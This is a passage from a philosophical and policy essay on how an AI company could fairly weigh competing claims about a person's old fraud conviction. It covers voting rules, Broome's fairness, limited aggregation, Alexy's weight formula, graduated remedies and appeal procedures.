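Ordinary practice is far from this. Companies often pay annotators to compare a model's answers, then train it towards the ones they prefer. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that the result can be biased if some groups are over-represented among the annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) adds that existing ways of collecting preferences cannot detect some of them, and introduces a dataset meant to include more people's views. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers how to divide a limited budget for human feedback among types of people, given explicit priorities about whose welfare matters most. A company could use such a method to hear more from people with old criminal convictions and from crime victims.

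AI agents could also stand in for people who are absent. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes agents that represent diverse perspectives when people develop policy. In a simplified version with 746 participants, people preferred these agents to a process with a single AI. The researchers recommend using agents to extend human participation, not replace it, which seems wise. An agent playing "a person with an old conviction" might raise a point everyone else missed, but Lind could not correct the agent if it got the point wrong.

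*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many communities, particularly Indigenous groups, object to having their data and opinions collected to train AI. These communities need a way to refuse without their refusal becoming more training data.

Even when the right people take part, the outcome can depend on the voting method. Suppose 23 people rank three policies for questions about private individuals with old convictions. Under "Mention", the model states the conviction. Under "Wait", it does so only for users who ask about it. Under "Explain", it states the conviction with its date and other context. The numbers come from an example by Conitzer and colleagues.

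| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Mention | Wait | Explain |
| 4 | Mention | Explain | Wait |
| 9 | Wait | Explain | Mention |
| 4 | Explain | Mention | Wait |
| 2 | Explain | Wait | Mention |

The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. Under this method, Explain wins with 25 points, ahead of Wait with 24 and Mention with 20. Under instant runoff, Explain drops out because it has the fewest first choices, and Mention then beats Wait by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the policies two at a time. Mention beats Wait 12–11, Wait beats Explain 13–10 and Explain beats Mention 15–8, so no policy beats both of the others. The method drops the narrowest of these results, and Wait wins. Each policy wins under one method, so a company should choose its method before it sees the votes.

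The company should also expect people to vote strategically. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, someone who honestly rates an answer at 3 out of 10 expects two others to give it a 6. By reporting 0, they can pull the average down from 5 to 4. The median stays at 6, so it is a better choice if the company fears organised campaigns. The company would also have to stop people from voting with several accounts, or a reputation firm could outvote everybody else.

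With these precautions, a vote is a reasonable way to choose a general policy. Most voters do not know whether they will one day be the person with a past, the victim or the investor, so they have some reason to consider all three. They can compare policies without discussing anyone by name, and those who lose the vote can campaign to change the policy.

A vote on Lind alone would be much less fair. Most voting methods satisfy a condition called anonymity, meaning the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. That is attractive when everyone has a similar stake, but Lind's job may depend on the result. Conitzer and colleagues discuss giving some people's input more weight, for example because they have more experience. A company could also weight votes by stake, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest, but it would first have to judge how much each person stood to lose, which is most of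 what it wanted the vote to decide. Every voter would also have to read about the conviction to vote on hiding it.

A general policy will not decide Lind's case by itself either. "Leave out old convictions unless they are still relevant" does not settle whether 17 years is long enough or whether a fraud is relevant to gardening. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely settle how they should be applied, and cites findings that when annotators compare two answers, the principles often conflict or favour neither. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges, who also have to interpret abstract principles, but finds that annotators have far too much discretion and too little scrutiny. Somebody therefore has to weigh the claims of the people involved and give reasons.

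### Claims in proportion to their strength

Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling's *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) treats AI alignment as a matter of dealing fairly with the claims of different parties. John Broome's *Fairness* (1990) gives the best-known account of what this involves. In Broome's sense, a person has a claim to something when a reason for them to have it is also a duty owed to them. For example, parents owe their children attention, so the children have a claim to it. On his account, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims must be treated equally.

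The people in Lind's case differ in what they are owed. Lind can say that a company owes private individuals some restraint in what it repeats about them. The victim is owed a truthful account of the crime, and the dentist is owed care not to confuse the two Mara Linds. Nobody owes a bored neighbour the enjoyment of reading about the fraud.

Piller points out in *Treating Broome Fairly* that the theory leaves open what a claim is a claim to, which matters a great deal in Lind's case. If the victim has a claim to the survival of the record, the newspaper's web page largely satisfies it. Only full disclosure would satisfy a claim that everyone who meets Lind should learn of the fraud. The claim to the record's survival is more plausible, because the court sentenced Lind for the fraud but did not order that people be told about it for the rest of Lind's life.

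On Broome's account, fairness concerns only how people fare compared with one another. If two people have equal claims to a medicine, giving it to neither is perfectly fair. But wasting the medicine would usually be wrong, so Broome recommends a lottery, which at least gives them equal chances. Other considerations can also outweigh fairness. Broome (1998) argues in *Kamm on fairness* that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that you should save the five because that does so much more good.

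Removal disputes differ from the medicine case because refusing to act favors one side. Suppose a brother and sister have equal authority over their dead mother's voice, and only the brother wants an AI copy of it. Refusing to make the copy gives the sister everything she asked for. If the siblings cannot agree, a coin toss would be fairer, but the company must toss only once. If it tossed again for every user, somebody would soon hear the voice and could record it.

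Broome suggests deciding between unequal claims by a lottery with unequal odds. Brad Hooker finds this highly implausible when one person needs a medicine to survive and another needs it to save a little finger. Even if a life is a thousand times as important, he sees no reason to give the finger a one in a thousand chance. Piller agrees that the stronger claim should simply win when the difference is large, and argues that Broome's theory allows this because a win for the much weaker claim would be seriously unfair. Piller finds weighted lotteries more attractive when claims are nearly equal. In *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, Sharadin defends weighted lotteries against several objections, including that nobody could calculate the right odds.

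*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that applies Broome's theory to AI, argues for adding randomness to automated decisions. But a lottery would be a strange choice for most removal requests because they allow a compromise, unlike a decision about who gets a medicine. A chatbot can mention a conviction in some circumstances and leave it out in others, so each side can get part of what it wants.

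### Do many small losses add up?

Claims are harder to compare when one person faces a serious harm and a very large number of people face a trivial one, as in Scanlon's case of a technician whose rescue would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Chris Bertram (2006) doubted that most people would share the intuition that the technician should be rescued at once.

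In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) describes three positions. Under pure aggregation, enough mild headaches can outweigh a death. Under anti-aggregation, the strongest claim always wins, so you should save one person from death even if a million others will be paralysed. Many people reject both and prefer limited aggregation, under which enough paralyses can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. Scanlon, who holds a view of this kind, thinks that numbers matter when the smaller harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one.

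Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this idea into a procedure. A person's claim is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would otherwise be. You disregard any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest competing claim, then choose the option that satisfies the remaining claims with the greatest total strength.

Suppose ten million users would each find an answer about Lind slightly less interesting if it left out the conviction. Under Voorhoeve's procedure, their disappointment has no weight against the loss of Lind's livelihood, however many they are. If forty people were about to invest their savings with Lind, all their claims would count, and together they could outweigh Lind's. A company should therefore ask whether anyone has something serious at stake in keeping the information, not how many people might look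 it up.

Tomlin found a problem with limited aggregation when each side includes both strong and weak claims. For example, say you can save either one person from death or ten people from severe impairment, and the ten narrowly outweigh the one. Ten people facing mild impairment are then added to each side. If you compare every claim with the strongest one on the opposite side, the mild impairments on the dying person's side count because they are compared with severe impairments, while those on the other side don't because they are compared with a death. Adding the same claims to both sides can therefore reverse the decision. Comparing every claim with the strongest on either side avoids this result, but Tomlin argues that it has other counterintuitive consequences. Mann defends limited aggregation against these criticisms in *The relevance view*.

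The problem could easily arise in practice, since the people who want information kept often include a victim, a newspaper and many curious readers. A rough version of the view still seems safe in extreme cases, where idle curiosity should not count against somebody's livelihood but lost savings should. A company will have to use its judgement about losses in between.

A trivial interest may not be enough to break a tie. Frances Kamm imagines a choice between saving one person's life and saving another's while also curing a third person's sore throat. In *How to Count Sore Throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé explain why it might be right to ignore the sore throat and toss a coin. When two people have equal claims to rescue, each is owed a 50% chance of it, and a sore throat is too minor to justify taking that chance away. By the same reasoning, if the claims of Lind and the victim were exactly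 equal, a neighbour's curiosity should not decide between them, though the dentist's interest in keeping patients might be strong enough to do so.

Even under limited aggregation, a long series of removals could shrink the public record. The general policy is the right place to address this risk, for example by letting the model describe old cases without names.

### Alexy's weight formula

Courts often have to balance one basic right against another. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, set out the structure of their reasoning in a formula:

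```
W(i,j) = (I_i × W_i × R_i) / (I_j × W_j × R_j)
```

- i is the principle that a measure would restrict, such as privacy, and j is the principle that competes with it, such as freedom of information.
- I_i is how severely the measure would interfere with i in the case at hand.
- I_j is how severely j would suffer without the measure.
- W_i and W_j are the abstract weights of the principles, which means their importance apart from any particular case. The right to life, for example, weighs more than a general freedom to do as one likes.
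- R_i and R_j are how reliable the factual assumptions on each side are.
- W(i,j) is the weight of i relative to j in this case.

Alexy gives an interference a value of 1 if it is light, 2 if it is moderate and 4 if it is serious. The same scale can be used for abstract weights, which cancel out if equal. Reliable assumptions get 1, plausible ones ½, and those that are not evidently false ¼. If the result is above 1, principle i prevails and the measure is unjustified. If it is below 1, principle j prevails. If it is exactly 1, there is a stalemate and the decision-maker is free to choose.

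One of Alexy's examples concerns the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A regional court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 German marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered this a serious interference with free expression, which corresponds to a 4. It considered the harm from "born Murderer" moderate at most, a 2, because the magazine had made similar jokes about others, including the federal president. Free expression therefore prevailed, with a result of 4/2 = 2. But the court considered "cripple" a serious humiliation, also a 4. The result was 4/4 = 1, and the court let the damages for this word stand.

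### Deciding about Mara Lind

The measure to examine is a chatbot's practice of mentioning the conviction to anyone who asks who Mara Lind is. Principle i is Lind's privacy, and principle j is the public's access to the information, including the interests of the victim and the newspaper. Giving the two principles equal abstract weights is reasonable because privacy and freedom of information are both fundamental rights.

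Suppose first that Lind works as a gardener and sends the company a landlord's letter rejecting Lind because of the chatbot's answer. The interference with Lind's privacy is serious, because any landlord or employer could learn of the conviction in the same way for the rest of Lind's life. The letter makes this assessment reliable. If the chatbot stopped mentioning the conviction, the interference with public access would be moderate, because fewer people would find a true and lawful report, although the newspaper would keep it online. This assessment is also reliable. The result is (4 × 1) / (2 × 1) = 2, so Lind prevails.

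Suppose that Lind sells investments. Silence would seriously interfere with public access, because clients could hand over their savings without knowing about the fraud. Disclosure would also interfere less with Lind's privacy, because a client who turns Lind down over a fraud conviction is using relevant information that Lind has no claim to withhold. The remaining interference comes from landlords, neighbours and others with no money at stake learning of the conviction, and it is moderate. The result is (2 × 1) / (4 × 1) = ½, so the public prevails.

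| Lind's situation | Privacy (I × R) | Public access (I × R) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gardener with the landlord's letter | 4 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 2, Lind prevails |
| Gardener without evidence of harm | 4 × ½ | 2 × 1 | 1, stalemate |
| Investment seller | 2 × 1 | 4 × 1 | ½, the public prevails |
| Investment seller, if only a new fraud counts as harm | 2 × 1 | 4 × ½ | 1, stalemate |

The last row depends on how the company describes the clients' interest. Their loss is uncertain if they have a claim to safety from fraud, because Lind may never cheat anyone again, but certain if they have a claim to a warning, because silence deprives them of it. A claim to a warning is the better description, because clients should be able to decide for themselves whether a fraud in 2009 still matters. Alexy's formula does not settle the case of the gardener without evidence, but if the dispute were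 with a search engine, European data protection law would resolve a stalemate in Lind's favour.

An obvious objection is that these numbers are invented. Jürgen Habermas argued that balancing has no rational standards, so it is either arbitrary or follows custom unreflectively. The German jurist Bernhard Schlink thought that it comes down to subjective decisions. Alexy replies that judges give understandable reasons for calling an interference serious or light, and that others can criticise those reasons. He concedes that nobody can measure precisely how serious an interference is and that the numbers only illustrate judgements.

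But the choice of numbers sometimes affects the result. If a serious interference counted as 3 instead of 4, the gardener without evidence would score 1.5/2 = 0.75 and lose. Alexy prefers a scale that doubles at each step because protection should grow faster than the severity of an interference. On a finer, nine-step version of this scale, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street scores 256. Alexy's argument is a good reason to use a steep scale, but it does not show that "serious" is worth exactly twice as much as "moderate". A company should therefore treat a result close to 1 as a sign that it needs more evidence or a compromise.

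The formula is most useful for making disagreements specific. The victim can object that silence is a serious interference rather than a moderate one, and the company has to answer that point. Outsiders can also work backwards from a decision, as Alexy does with a German ruling on cannabis. The court upheld the ban although the evidence that it was necessary was only plausible. Even if the danger to public health was serious (4), merely plausible evidence (½) reduces the weight on that side to 4 × ½ = 2, so the court cannot have regarded the ban as more than a moderate interference with liberty (2). An auditor could use a company's refusals in the same way to find out how seriously it takes privacy.

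### How much to change

Balancing is only one part of the legal test Alexy describes. A measure must also be suitable, meaning it works, and necessary, meaning no milder measure would work as well. A company that sides with Lind should therefore not go straight to the strongest remedy. It has at least four options.

| Remedy | Victim | Newspaper | Dentist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full removal from the model and from answers based on web searches | Cannot get the chatbot to confirm the fraud | Keeps its page but gets no readers from the chatbot | Avoids confusion with Lind, but the change may damage what the model knows about the dentist |
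| Silence unless the user asks about the fraud | Can still get an account of it | Gets readers who are interested in the case | Patients who ask about the dentist do not see the conviction |
| Added context, such as the date and Lind's record since | The fraud stays visible, but as something long past | Gets a link, with a note on the report's age | Benefits if the context says that there are two Mara Linds |
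| No change | The fraud stays as visible as before | No effect | Patients may still take the dentist for the offender |

The best option for Lind the gardener is for the model to mention the fraud only if the user asks about it. Like delisting, this mainly affects people who know only Lind's name. The victim loses little, and the newspaper loses mainly readers who were not looking for its report.

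A general question about criminal records should not count as asking about the fraud. An employer could ask "Does this person have a criminal record?" about every applicant, and an honest answer would give Lind almost no protection. The remedy should therefore apply unless the user shows some knowledge of the case, for example by naming the scheme or the court. The chatbot could decline to answer general questions about any private individual's criminal record, whether or not they have one, so that a refusal would reveal nothing about Lind. The chatbot could also tell anyone considering an investment how to check a seller's licence with the financial regulator.

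If Lind sells investments, adding context is better. The chatbot should mention the conviction when a user asks about Lind's work or whether to invest, and say that it dates from 2009 and that no later offence is known. It need not mention the conviction when someone asks who sings in the local choir. If Lind were running for finance minister, the chatbot's answers should stay as they are, except that it should still distinguish Lind from the dentist.

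Full removal is excessive for a public conviction, though it suits more dangerous information, such as the address of someone in hiding.

### A procedure that both sides can accept

Reasonable people will sometimes score these cases differently, so the losing side also needs a reason to accept the outcome. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin considered a similar problem in *Limits to Health Care* (1997). Health insurers have to refuse some treatments, and patients disagree about which refusals are fair. Daniels and Sabin proposed four conditions for a legitimate decision:

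- **Publicity:** the organisation publishes its decisions and its reasons.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
- **Appeal:** people can challenge a decision, and the organisation can revise it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

AI companies now meet few of these conditions. OpenAI publishes the factors it considers but no decided cases. It could release short anonymised decisions, such as "private individual, fraud, 17 years ago, manual work: omitted unless the user asks about the case". The next requester could then see what to expect without the company repeating Lind's name. The company would have to leave out more detail when the facts are unusual, since readers might recognise the person.

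Relevance rules out some reasons, such as a requester's ability to cause bad publicity. But Lind's reasons and the victim's are both plainly relevant, so the company still has to weigh them. Gabriel argues that AI systems to which norms of justice apply must meet a standard of public justification, and that their effects on the worst-off need particular attention. That would at least prevent a company from listening most carefully to those who can afford lawyers.

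Appeal is the hardest condition to meet for the victim, because people cannot challenge a removal they do not know about. A solution could be based on English probate law, where anyone who doubts a will can enter a caveat. This stops the registry from approving the will until the dispute is dealt with. A victim or newspaper could likewise ask an AI company to consult them before it decides any future request about a particular case. The company would then have to contact only people who already knew about the conviction, although they would learn that Lind had made a request. It could not offer everyone a full hearing, but few requests are likely to attract a caveat.

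Enforcement requires someone outside the company with access to the files. In Europe, a data protection authority could review a sample of decisions, including approvals. Elsewhere, the company would have to voluntarily give an independent auditor the same access.

### Reversible remedies first

The company has to do something while a dispute continues. A reversible remedy such as a filter is usually the best start, because the company can remove it if the victim's evidence turns out to be stronger.

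But a change that is easy to undo in software can still cause permanent harm. If Lind is a gardener, leaving the answer unchanged during the dispute can do lasting damage, because an employer who has read about the conviction cannot forget it. If Lind sells investments, a client may lose their savings during a month of silence, and restoring the answer will not bring the money back. The company should therefore ask which mistake would do more lasting harm to people. That test favours temporarily withholding the answer about the gardener and temporarily adding context to the answer about the investment seller.

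Temporary measures also tend to become permanent when nobody has a reason to revisit them. A filter should have a review date, and the requester should have to say if their work has changed. The same caution applies to preservation. If an archive and a data subject disagree about a record, the archive can close the record to the public while it decides, since it could not restore the only copy if it destroyed it.

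Some cases should skip this stage. If a company has trained a model on stolen medical records, it should start deleting the records from its datasets without making patients wait through a series of filters. No newspaper or victim has a claim to keep the records there, so there is little to balance.

### When a guild should negotiate

Individual requests are a poor way to settle questions that thousands of people share. An illustrator who wants payment for training cannot find out what other illustrators received, and the developer loses almost nothing if one of them refuses. A guild can pay for a lawyer, compare offers and withhold enough work for the developer to care. The developer also benefits because it can make one agreement instead of answering thousands of letters. Both sides have a reason to negotiate before any work is withdrawn, since a guild that withdraws everything at once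 can damage a model more than scattered individuals can.

Guilds work best on matters where members have similar interests and a general rule will do, such as prices, credits and the format of opt-outs. A majority vote is acceptable on these matters for the same reasons it is acceptable on general policy. But if 600 of 1,000 members want to license their work and 400 do not, the majority should be able to set the terms only for members who choose to join the licence. Otherwise the guild would be licensing work that the 400 had asked to withhold. Artists who never joined the guild should remain free to make their own requests.

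Opposed requests are harder to decide when a community holds knowledge in common. If an Indigenous community regards a sacred story as belonging to all its members, a member who licenses it to a developer takes something from the others, and an individual right to leave the agreement does not solve the problem. The community's own institutions should normally decide, but a developer would still have to find out who has authority to speak for the community and whether members who disagree had a chance to be heard.

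Collective negotiation works much less well for personal matters. A guild of financial advisers might agree with an AI company on how long a disciplinary record should appear in answers about its members. The guild's leaders would have an interest in a short period, and the clients who need the warning would not take part in the negotiation, so a regulator or a consumer group should also take part. Whether Lind's own conviction still matters should be decided separately, with Lind and the victim each able to speak for themselves.
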